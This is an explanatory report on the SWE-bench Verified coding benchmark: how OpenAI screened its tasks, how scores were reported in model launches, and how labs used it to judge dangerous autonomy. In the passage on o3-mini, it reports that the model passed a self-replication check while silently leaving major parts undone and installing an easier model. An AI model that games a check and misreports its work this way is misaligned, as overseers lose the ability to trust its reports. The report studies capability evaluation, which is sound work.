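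Scaffolds still matter. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, upgraded its scaffold, test environments and limits on how much text a model may process. It then retested key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the improvement as significant but does not give its size. Because all three changed together, nobody can attribute the rise to the scaffold alone. The new scaffold is still a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools. After each turn, it tells the model how much of its allowance remains, and models rarely reach the limits unless they get stuck. Epoch's default chart now omits all results from before the upgrade.

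## How OpenAI and the authors made SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024 the best agent resolved 20 percent of SWE-bench tasks, and nobody knew how many of the rest could be resolved at all. This mattered to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, because it used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "medium" level of autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If a task's tests reject every reasonable repair, even a capable model fails it. Many such tasks would make models look less autonomous than they were, and OpenAI could fail to notice when a model reached the medium level.

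OpenAI reported that some tests rejected correct repairs, that many issues were too vague to act on, and that some test environments were so hard to set up that tests failed regardless of the patch. It credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these faults. OpenAI then worked with the Princeton authors on a new grading harness, released in June 2024, and on SWE-bench Verified, released on 13 August. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that paid developers had screened.

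### A warning nobody could guess

OpenAI's main example is task 14520 from scikit-learn. A user noticed that a class for turning documents into numbers has a `copy` setting that has no effect. He linked to the two relevant lines of code and asked whether he was missing something.

A programmer who had only this text would have to decide whether there was a bug at all and, if so, whether to make the setting work, delete it, or leave it in place and warn people not to use it. The maintainers chose to add a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature still exists but will be removed in a later release. The hidden test checks for both the warning and its text, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and then names the release that will remove the setting. The maintainers settled on this wording in the pull request discussion, which the model isn't given.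 A model would therefore score zero if its warning instead said that the `copy` setting has no effect.

The problem can occur even when the issue is clear. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes Django task 15869, whose issue is a plain request to deprecate a template filter. The test again requires the maintainers' exact message, so a model that did only what was requested would almost certainly fail.

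For contrast, OpenAI shows a SymPy task in which the user reports an expression that crashes the program. The test checks that the same expression gives the right result, so any working fix will pass.

### The new grading harness

To address the environment problem, the original authors fixed the version of every package in April 2024, but results still varied with the computer and its settings, according to SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024).

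The new harness uses Docker to build an isolated system for each task in three layers. The first layer holds the software that all tasks need. The second is one of about 60 environments, each shared by several tasks. The third is specific to the task and holds its code and remaining packages. Keeping every layer takes about 2,000 gigabytes, so by default the harness deletes the third layer of each system after a run and keeps about 100 gigabytes.

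The team tested the harness by grading the maintainers' fixes, which should always pass. They passed reliably on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks. On the other five, a model could submit a fix identical to the maintainers' and still fail.

Some Verified tasks still did not run reliably on every organization's system. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 for this reason, for instance because a test needs the internet. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later repaired the other 11 and used all 500. The omissions probably matter little, since Epoch calculated that dropping its 16 tasks would move one model's score from 59.9 to 59.8 percent.

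### Three developers per task

OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python and gave them 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, about three-quarters of the total. Its engineers had first carefully labelled 50 tasks, and each developer had to pass a test based on those tasks. The developers didn't need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to read the code.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* ask each developer to imagine being told to resolve the issue with full access to the code and no chance to ask questions. The developer must not read the discussion below the issue, since the model won't see it. He labels the clarity of the issue, then studies the gold patch and the tests and labels those, with a written reason of at least 100 characters each time. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

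| Label | The issue | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear about what a solution needs | Every possible solution passes |
| 1 | Has gaps, but one reading is sensible | Most correct solutions pass, some unusual ones may not |
| 2 | Vague about what would count as a solution | Some perfectly reasonable solutions fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or about something else |

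The instructions use the scikit-learn task as their example of a 2 for the issue and a 3 for the tests.

Three developers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the highest label. It discarded every task that had a 2 or 3 on either scale, or for which a developer reported another major problem, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

The developers judged the issue too vague in 38.3 percent of tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1 percent. OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of tasks for these and other reasons. The first two figures add up to 99.4, so at least 31.1 percent of tasks must have had both problems. At least four in five of the vague issues therefore also came with unfair tests, which makes sense because a vague issue allows several readings and the maintainers' tests usually allow only one. Unfair tests were much the larger problem, since vague issues and everything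 else removed only another 7.2 percent of tasks.

About 539 of the 1,699 tasks (31.7 percent) remained after filtering. OpenAI kept as many of the tasks that would take over an hour as it could, then filled the rest of the 500 places at random, so the 39 or so tasks it left out were all shorter ones.

### How much of SWE-bench was broken

It would be a mistake to read 68.3 percent as the share of broken tasks, because a rule that acts on any single objection removes many tasks that most people would accept. Suppose that each developer objects to a task with probability p, regardless of what the other two think. The task survives only if all three accept it, so

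(1 − p)³ = 0.317, which gives p ≈ 0.32.

On this assumption, each developer objected to only about 32 percent of tasks, less than half the share that OpenAI removed.

The assumption is unrealistic because all three developers judged the same issue and tests. Any careful reader would object to the scikit-learn task, while hardly anyone would object to the SymPy one. When objections overlap like this, each developer has to object more often to remove the same total. The average objection rate must therefore have been above 32 percent, and it would have been 68.3 percent if the three had always agreed.

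The developers often disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement in OpenAI's published labels on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the issues (0.21 elsewhere in the paper), while researchers usually require at least about 0.67 to rely on labels. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reused only the tasks on which all three developers agreed, and also removed some evident labelling errors. This left 1,076 tasks for clarity and 833 for tests, so about half of the 1,699 tasks had no reliable label for the tests.

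Oliva and colleagues tried the same procedure on 840 tasks from another collection, with seven software-engineering researchers who met weekly to settle their differences. After seven weeks and about 882 hours, the researchers' agreement had never reached the minimum either, so OpenAI's developers were not unusually careless. Oliva and colleagues concluded that whether a test is fair is partly a matter of opinion.

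Milder rules removed far fewer tasks. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark in other programming languages, two people labelled each task and then agreed on one verdict, which removed about a third of the tasks. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) used a similar rating scale and excluded 24.8 percent of its candidates. The tasks differ, so these rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, but they suggest that much of its 68.3 percent removal rate came from its stricter rule. OpenAI called the filtering "likely to be overzealous" and accepted losing good tasks to be more confident in the rest.

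GPT-4o's results also imply that some of the discarded tasks were solvable. With Agentless, its best scaffold, it scored 16 percent on the full benchmark and 33.2 percent on Verified. If every discarded task had been impossible, all its successes would have been among the remaining tasks, and it would have scored about 50 percent on them. Since it scored 33.2 percent, it must have resolved roughly 8 percent of the discarded tasks.

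### Was the new test easier?

A score that doubles when the test changes could mean that someone removed the hard tasks. The developers had also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the code. Of the tasks in Verified, they put 196 at under 15 minutes, 259 at 15 minutes to an hour, and only 45 at over an hour. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that just three tasks had an estimate of more than four hours. The maintainers' repairs averaged 5 changed lines in the under-15-minute group and 14 in the next.

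The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers complete four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks is a small sample, and nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the code.

OpenAI acknowledged that Verified contains a larger share of short tasks than the original. To show that this did not explain the higher scores, it grouped the tasks by estimated time and compared the average scores of several scaffolds within each group. If the share of short tasks were the only difference, scores within each group would be no higher than on the original, as was the case with Lite. On Verified, scores rose within the groups too, most clearly in the two shortest. OpenAI took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

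The check does answer the simplest objection, that GPT-4o scored higher only because Verified has a larger share of quick tasks. In the original benchmark, 77.8 percent of tasks were estimated to take under an hour, compared with 91 percent in Verified. Even if GPT-4o had never resolved a longer task, this shift alone would have raised its score from 16 percent to only about 19 percent.

But the screening removed a much larger share of the long tasks. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, so the 45 in Verified should be nearly all the long tasks that passed, or 12 percent. About 37 percent of the shorter tasks passed. A likely reason is that a long repair introduces more names, messages and design choices that the issue leaves open and the tests may depend on. Verified has so few long tasks that we cannot learn much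 about them from OpenAI's check.

The time estimates also leave out the work of finding out what the user wants. When an issue was too ambiguous to solve, developers were told to estimate the time as if someone had already clarified it. A repair that takes five minutes after clarification would go into the shortest group, even if getting that clarity is most of the work. Removing such tasks raises scores within the group, as does removing impossible ones, and OpenAI's comparison cannot separate the two effects. A fair exam can leave out tasks that require guessing, but the omission matters more for a measure of autonomy, because an agent working alone will often receive vague requests and have to interpret them sensibly. Brand and Denain make the related point that the screening removed issues an engineer could have resolved with more context.

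So Verified measures the repair of clearly described bugs better than the original did, but covers less of the rest of a programmer's job. Its tasks are also more concentrated in one project, Django, which supplies nearly half of them, up from 37 percent in the original.

### Wrong patches that pass

A test can reject a correct repair, as in the scikit-learn task, or accept a wrong one. OpenAI's screening looked mainly for the first error. The instructions' section on tests is headed "False Negatives", and its one graded question is whether all reasonable solutions would pass. A test that almost any patch would pass could therefore get the best label. Developers could report such a test only under "other major issues", a yes-or-no question that does not mention weak tests.

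This follows from the Preparedness team's fear of overlooking a dangerous ability. A company with that worry will look first for reasons why scores are too low. The screening therefore pushed scores up, because it removed tasks that agents failed unfairly but left in most of those they passed unfairly. In a later audit of coding benchmarks, OpenAI aimed to check that both successes and failures were genuine.

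The screening missed cases even of the error it was meant to find. A Pylint task in Verified has a test that calls a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, although the developers had been warned about this problem in their instructions. Brand and Denain looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had resolved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of Verified was faulty. OpenAI found more faulty tasks in a larger audit in 2026.

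### A company curating its own test

OpenAI sells coding models, and customers came to use Verified to compare such models, so it is reasonable to ask whether OpenAI should choose the questions.

High scores help OpenAI sell a model, but under its Preparedness Framework they also count as evidence of a risk that the company has promised to manage. Removing impossible tasks raises every model's score, so the change gave OpenAI no obvious advantage over its rivals. Picking tasks that its own models could resolve would have given it one, but OpenAI says it selected tasks using the developers' labels and a random draw, without considering model results.

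Two of the Princeton authors, Jimenez and Yang, co-wrote the announcement with 14 others, declaring that Verified supersedes both the original benchmark and Lite. Their agreement gave the new subset an official standing that OpenAI could not have given it alone. They also knew the tasks better than anyone. But they were not independent reviewers, because they too gained from a benchmark that the largest companies trusted. Cognition, whose agent Devin was competing on the benchmark, also contributed ideas for the design of the new harness, according to the report on it.

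The Princeton team could not afford to pay people to write tests, so it's hard to see who besides OpenAI would have done the work. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the screening took engineers about 2,265 hours and that labelling costs around $100 per task, which would put the total for 1,699 tasks near $170,000.

OpenAI's best safeguard was publishing its instructions and all the labels, including those for the tasks it removed. Anyone who finds the rule for removing tasks too strict can apply a milder one. The low agreement between developers is publicly known only because outsiders could compute it from the labels. But the labels cover only the questions OpenAI chose to ask. Developers did not have to grade how easily a wrong patch would pass, so the labels can't be used to systematically find tasks that would accept wrong patches.

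## How the score became a standard figure in model launches

On 22 October 2024, ten weeks after the release of Verified, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that it resolved 49 percent of the tasks in Verified, compared with 45 percent for the best earlier system. The model's previous version had resolved 33.4 percent, according to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*. A week later the upgraded model became available in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and Anthropic told Copilot's users in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GitHub Copilot* (2024) that it beat every publicly available model on Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI called the score "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases".

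### Why companies chose this benchmark

Anthropic's account of the October result explained why the benchmark was popular. The tasks came from actual projects, while many other coding tests used contest or interview-style puzzles. No system had yet reached 50 percent, so better models could still score much higher. There was little room left on the older HumanEval, where the same Claude model scored 93.7 percent according to the Copilot announcement. The SWE-bench score also measured a whole agent, so a small company could compete by building a good scaffold around somebody else's model. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes one such entry, which reached 65.4 percent on the start-up's first submission.

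Automatic grading lets a company test each new version of a model, although the runs cost more than those of earlier benchmarks. One of Anthropic's example repairs took 12 steps, but many successful repairs took hundreds of turns and over 100,000 tokens.

The benchmark's task also resembled the work of a product that AI companies wanted to sell. In February 2025 Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced a new model together with a tool that searches a customer's code, edits it and runs its tests. Buyers of such a tool want to know how often it repairs real software, and Verified gives one number for that. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025) observes that individual programmers can ignore benchmarks once they like a model, but that large organisations use benchmarks to decide whether to consider a model at all. It also compares the tests that Anthropic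 and Google chose for their launches in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's seven leaned towards agents and coding, while Google's eleven covered a wider range. Both lists included Verified, the only test on Google's list that came close to agentic work.

Public coverage tended to leave out the qualifications. The TechRadar headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex with a 74.5% success rate on real world coding* describes a resolve rate on Python repairs from 12 projects as a success rate for programming in general.

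### The scores from October 2024 to February 2026

| Date | Model | Score | Tasks run | Scaffold | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 49.0% | 500 | Command line and file editor | One |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 489 | The same two tools and a planning tool | One |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3% | 489 | As above | Several, with a selector |
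| Apr 2025 | o3 | 69.1% | 477 | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 500 | Command line and file editor | One |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79.4% | 500 | As above | Several, with a selector |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 500 | Command line and file editor | One |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.2% | 500 | As above | Several, with a selector |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | Not stated, with an added prompt | Not stated |
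| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 500 | Prompts published separately | One, averaged over five runs |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), and those for the Claude 4 models come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*. The Gemini 3 Pro figure comes from Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.5 with rival models, which doesn't detail how Google's model was run.

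Single-attempt scores rose by about 26 points in the first ten months and by 6 points in the next three or four. OpenAI described the second rise, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, as the progress of the six months before February 2026 and took it as a sign of slowing, but all of it had happened by November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8 percent, or 81.42 percent with a modified prompt. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) calls the higher score's half-point gain over Opus 4.5 the smallest step in the Claude series.

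These figures don't support a claim in the AI Index 2026, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, that performance on Verified rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in one year. The starting point is about right for early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7 percent. But a year later the best announced scores were about 81 percent, a rise of about 17 points rather than 40. Even the 93.9 percent that Anthropic reported later in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview would leave about 30 of the 500 tasks unresolved. The claim is wrong about the percentage of tasks resolved, though it could be true of another measure, such as a score relative to human performance.

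### Tasks left out

OpenAI left 23 unreliable tasks out of GPT-5's run. A score of 74.9 percent on the remaining 477 means that GPT-5 resolved about 357 tasks:

0.749 × 477 ≈ 357

GPT-5's score on the full benchmark would be 357/500, or 71.4 percent, if the 23 omitted tasks were counted as failures, and 380/500, or 76 percent, if it had resolved all of them. The published score lies between these limits, but where the full score would have fallen can't be determined from the announcement.

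SWE-bench's own rule supports the lower figure, because it counts a test that produces no result as failed. The argument for the higher figure is that the model isn't responsible for a faulty test environment. Some tasks that fail on one company's computers run well elsewhere. Epoch AI noted that of the 16 tasks it leaves out of its own runs, at least one model had already resolved 11 on the SWE-bench team's system.

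The omissions are not a random sample either. Django supplies nearly half of Verified but only 2 of the 23 tasks OpenAI omitted, while the charting library Matplotlib supplies 7. If a model is unusually good or bad at fixing Matplotlib, leaving these tasks out changes its score more than leaving out 23 random tasks would.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran on 489 tasks, the same calculation gives a range of 62.3 to 64.5 percent. These ranges are small compared with the rise in scores over the whole period, but large compared with the gap between competing launches. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in the same week of August 2025 as GPT-5, with a score of 74.5 percent on all 500 tasks. GPT-5's published score was 0.4 points higher, but it would be 3 points lower than Opus 4.1's if its omitted tasks counted as failures.

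OpenAI published the names of the 23 tasks it left out, so a competitor could drop the same ones and compute a directly comparable score. The launch posts of 2025 instead listed 477-task and 500-task scores side by side. Anthropic mentioned the difference in the appendix to its Claude 4 announcement.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

Each developer also ran its models in its own scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can change a score far more than the omissions do. Anthropic kept its scaffold simple and fairly constant. It let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its own steps with two tools, added a planning tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and removed that tool for Claude 4. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that emphasized checking its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI reported that the same prompt did not help o3, so the comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is probably fair, but it is unknown whether such a prompt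 would have helped Claude.

Companies also tend to publish the score from the better of two settings. Opus 4.5's headline figure was 80.9 percent, which it scored without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. With extended thinking, it scored 80.6 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* puts the model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.3 points in a passage on effort settings, while the company's results table for the launch implies 3.7 points.

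Repeated attempts make a much larger difference. For its "high compute" scores, Anthropic had the model attempt each task several times in parallel. The company then discarded the patches that broke the repository's existing tests, much as Agentless had done, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. This raised Opus 4's score from 72.5 to 79.4 percent and Sonnet 4's from 72.7 to 80.2 percent.

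The selector never sees the hidden tests, so the procedure does not cheat, and the result is not a pass@k score. But Interconnects objected that customers could not use the selector, which made the higher scores a poor guide to the performance they would get. It proposed reporting such scores only when the method is part of a product. That rule is sensible for buyers, but the higher score is more relevant to what a well-funded group could do with a model, since such a group could build its own selector.

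Mixing the two kinds of score distorts the trend. Sonnet 4 reached 80.2 percent with a selector in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 80.9 percent with single attempts in November. Those figures differ by only 0.7 points, while the single-attempt scores of the same two models differ by 8.2. Anthropic's sales page *The best AI for developers* makes this mistake easy. It advertises Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the selector's 70.3 percent, nearly 7 points above the model's single-attempt score.

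Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 five times and reported the mean, which still describes a single attempt per task. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model resolves a slightly different set of tasks in each run, and the mean of five runs varies less than the score from one.

### How far chance can move a score

Averaging cannot remove the error that comes from having only 500 tasks. Maintainers fixed most of these bugs years ago, so a buyer wants to know how a model would do on similar ones. A different set of 500 would have given a different score.

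For a model that resolves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would typically vary between such sets, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.5 points, in each direction, so a published 80 percent is compatible with a true rate from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the formula assumes the tasks are independent and many of them come from the same few projects.

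If two models score 81 and 80 percent on separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.9 points, because the errors in both scores combine. By this standard, even OpenAI's six-point rise from 74.9 to 80.9 percent is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

That is too pessimistic when both models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set raises both scores and a hard one lowers both, so much of the error cancels out. Only the tasks on which the models disagree carry information about which is better. If b is the share that only the first model resolves and c the share that only the second resolves, the difference between the scores is b − c, and its standard error is

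√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose that the model scoring 81 percent alone solves 5.5 percent of the tasks (b), and the model scoring 80 percent alone solves 4.5 percent (c). The interval then extends about 2.8 points either way instead of 4.9, but that margin is still nearly three times the one-point lead.

A one-point lead can't be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if each model runs once. One point is five tasks, and the evidence is strongest when the leading model resolves every task its rival does plus five more. If the two models were equally good, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16, or 6.25 percent of the time. In practice, each model also resolves some tasks the other doesn't, which weakens the evidence further.

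GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3 and 76.2 percent, a difference equivalent to half a task. Larger gaps can be meaningful. Opus 4.5's 3-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 would be just large enough if the two models disagreed on no more than a tenth of the tasks. Checking this requires task-by-task results, but the launch posts give only totals.

Differences of this size can also come from outside the model. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 across cloud providers in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. With the same scaffold and tasks, the scores differed by as much as 1.2 points. A one-point lead for first place may therefore come from the provider, the prompt or luck, and the ranking could easily reverse on another set of bugs.

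Even a real lead of a few points may be hard to notice in use. Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* cites the programmer Simon Willison, who used a preview of Opus 4.5. When his access ended, he returned to Sonnet 4.5, which scores 3.7 points lower, and "kept on working at the same pace".

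## How developers used the score to judge dangerous autonomy

From 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench scores to help judge how dangerous a model was. Under the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The worst of the four grades became the model's overall grade. OpenAI would release a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

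OpenAI tracked autonomy because people could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it, and because a model would need autonomy to escape, improve itself or acquire resources. A model that could only take single steps on explicit instruction stayed at "low". A model could reach "medium" by acquiring resources or by carrying out well-specified coding tasks, and SWE-bench tests only the coding tasks. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the benchmark covered only "a narrow distribution of the Medium risk level".

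OpenAI's Preparedness team treated each test as an indicator, with a threshold that pointed to a possible risk level. If a model met or approached the threshold, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group studied the evidence and recommended a grade, so no score led to a grade automatically.

### How o3-mini reached "medium"

OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for autonomy in 2024. Its first model to reach medium was o3-mini, according to the system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) that OpenAI (2025) published on 31 January. In the card, OpenAI gives o3-mini's performance on SWE-bench Verified as the main reason, because it showed the model could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks.

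This was a reasonable use of the benchmark, since it measures the ability OpenAI wanted to detect. Verified's tasks are even more demanding than the definition required, because they come from large, real repositories when a toy repository would have been enough.

But the result depended heavily on the scaffold. The o3-mini model resolved 61 percent of the tasks with OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging, but only 39 percent with Agentless. The earlier model o1 had resolved 48 percent with Agentless, yet o3-mini was the first to reach medium. OpenAI gave no score for o1 with the internal tools, so some of the apparent difference in autonomy between the two models may come from the scaffold.

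The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model graded medium, so the new grade did not stop the launch. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards in response to this grade and the medium grades for persuasion and weapons.

o3-mini would have needed to do open-ended machine-learning research to reach "high", and OpenAI judged that it could not. One test behind that judgement, OpenAI PRs, works much like SWE-bench but uses pull requests by the company's own employees. o3-mini scored zero. OpenAI suspected that the model had misunderstood its tools, because it kept calling a command-line tool that did not exist, despite repeated corrections. That makes the score weak evidence that the model could not do a research engineer's work.

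OpenAI had better evidence from other tests. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, o3-mini did clearly worse than the older o1-preview. One task in a set related to self-replication was to run the language model Mistral 7B on a server. o3-mini sometimes passed the automatic check, but when staff read the records of those runs, they found that it had left major parts undone without saying so. In several runs it had installed an easier model instead. OpenAI did not count these passes, whereas standard SWE-bench grading does not include a manual review of runs that pass.

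### The 2025 framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, divides model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, became a tracked category, so OpenAI measures it for every major release and sets thresholds for it. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories" without thresholds, because OpenAI thought its account of how they could cause harm was not mature enough. SWE-bench was grouped under self-improvement. Survival and replication, which METR had in mind when it defined autonomy in 2023, no longer had a threshold that could block a release.

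OpenAI also abolished the low and medium grades, saying that they had played no part in how it ran the framework. This removed the level that SWE-bench had helped to detect. The remaining levels are far above bug repair:

- A model is "high" in self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI then requires stronger security against theft.
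- A model is "critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The sign could be a superhuman research agent, or a whole generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a threshold it sets in advance. If the results leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a study with outside experts. The group then weighs all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

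*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework requests tests for only a small minority of AI risks and requires no tests at all. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi thought that the 2023 version of the framework set the "high" threshold for autonomy too high. If he is right, a model could be correctly rated below "high" and still be dangerously autonomous.

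### Ruling a danger out

A coding test can help rule out dangerous research ability if the test is easier than the research. Anyone who can do the work of a good research engineer can presumably fix most clearly described bugs, so a model that cannot fix them probably cannot do the research. But a model may fix these bugs and still be unable to choose an experiment or interpret its result.

This argument also requires good elicitation, the effort to get a model to show everything it can do. OpenAI's second framework calls for the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

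Some invented numbers show how much these conditions matter. Suppose that developers initially see a 10 percent chance that their model has the dangerous ability. Suppose also that a model with this ability would pass the coding test 95 percent of the time, and a model without it 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous after it passes is

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26

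The same calculation for a model that fails gives 0.8 percent. The results change if the testers elicit badly or if nearly every model passes:

| Situation | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, good elicitation | 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| Same test, poor elicitation | 50% | 15% | 27% | 6% |
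| Saturated test | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2% |

If developers elicit a model's abilities well, a fail almost rules out dangerous autonomy, but a model that passes is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. A fail is much less reassuring if elicitation is poor. On a saturated test, a fail would still be informative, but fewer than one model in 20 would fail, and a pass would barely change the developers' estimate of the risk.

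OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the new framework, shows this reasoning in practice. It reports several tests of self-improvement, including these:

| Test | What the model does | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview coding | Solves 18 problems like those in OpenAI's job interviews | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs reported bugs | 71% | Not stated in the text |
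| OpenAI PRs | Reproduces changes by OpenAI staff | 44% | 39% |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 AI research papers from scratch | 18% | 24% |

The 71 percent comes from a "helpful-only" version of o3, which OpenAI trained to comply even with unsafe requests so that refusals would not hide its abilities. The score was the best of any OpenAI model at the time, and it could not rule out "high" on its own. OpenAI argued that the tasks are "much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant" and concluded from weaker results on harder tests that neither model had reached the threshold.

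That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it varies in strength. PaperBench supports it best, because a model that can't do most of the work of reproducing published research is unlikely to match a good research engineer. OpenAI PRs supports it less clearly, because OpenAI defines "high" by the model's effect on researchers, and an assistant that completes 44 percent of the changes in this test could already save them a lot of time. It is therefore not obvious what score would make a model "high", and OpenAI doesn't state one in its discussion of the results.

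The card also gives a reason not to infer research ability from coding scores. On Verified, o3 scored far above o1's 48 percent, although OpenAI used different scaffolds for the two models. On PaperBench, o3 scored five points below o1. That drop may be due to chance because the test used only 20 papers, but there is no sign that the large gain in bug repair brought a similar gain in reproducing research.

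OpenAI's published margins of error cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. The variation between different sets of tasks matters more for predicting how well a model would do research work that no test contains.

### Anthropic's hard subset

Anthropic also reports results on a "hard subset" of Verified as part of its autonomy tests in several system cards. By OpenAI's labels, 45 of Verified's 500 tasks would take more than an hour.

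A score on the full benchmark is a weak measure of performance on these 45 tasks. A model that resolved every shorter task and none of the 45 would still score 91 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent, leaving about 95 tasks unresolved, so in principle it could have failed all the hard ones. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, leaving about 30 unresolved, which guarantees only that it resolved about 15 of the 45. A developer worried about long, difficult work therefore has good reason to report these tasks separately.

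Anthropic never relied on the hard subset alone. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* discusses it in less than a page, in the section on autonomous AI research and development, after describing the threat and the threshold for concern. About seven pages then cover an internal suite in which the model works on AI research problems, such as training a language model, forecasting time series, teaching a simulated four-legged robot by trial and error, and writing a compiler. The card then covers a second internal suite and a survey about use of the model inside the company. In another card, Anthropic puts a data-cleaning task from METR between the hard subset and the internal suite.

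Forty-five tasks are a small sample for deciding whether a model needs further investigation. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at resolving half of them. Based on the standard error, a model that would resolve 50 percent of all such tasks could score anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent on a particular set of 45.

Faulty tasks could also make the alarm come too late. If five of the 45 tasks had tests that reject correct repairs, a model would need to resolve 23 of the other 40, or 57.5 percent, to reach half of the total. Memorised solutions could instead set off the alarm too early.

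### After the scores converged

OpenAI kept Verified among its self-improvement tests for some time after the score had stopped affecting any decisions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published in August for two models that anyone can download, still includes it. OpenAI reported that all the models it compared performed similarly, with o4-mini one percentage point above o3. By the calculation in the table of invented numbers, a safety team learns little from such a test, because models of quite different research ability may all pass it.

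OpenAI dropped SWE-bench from the self-improvement section of its card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a later coding model. The section lists four tests: OpenAI PRs, 30 competitions from MLE-bench, ten papers from PaperBench, and a question-and-answer test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Most of these are closer to AI research than bug repair is, so the change made the evidence more relevant. But their samples are small, so without SWE-bench's 477 tasks the evidence is also noisier in some respects.

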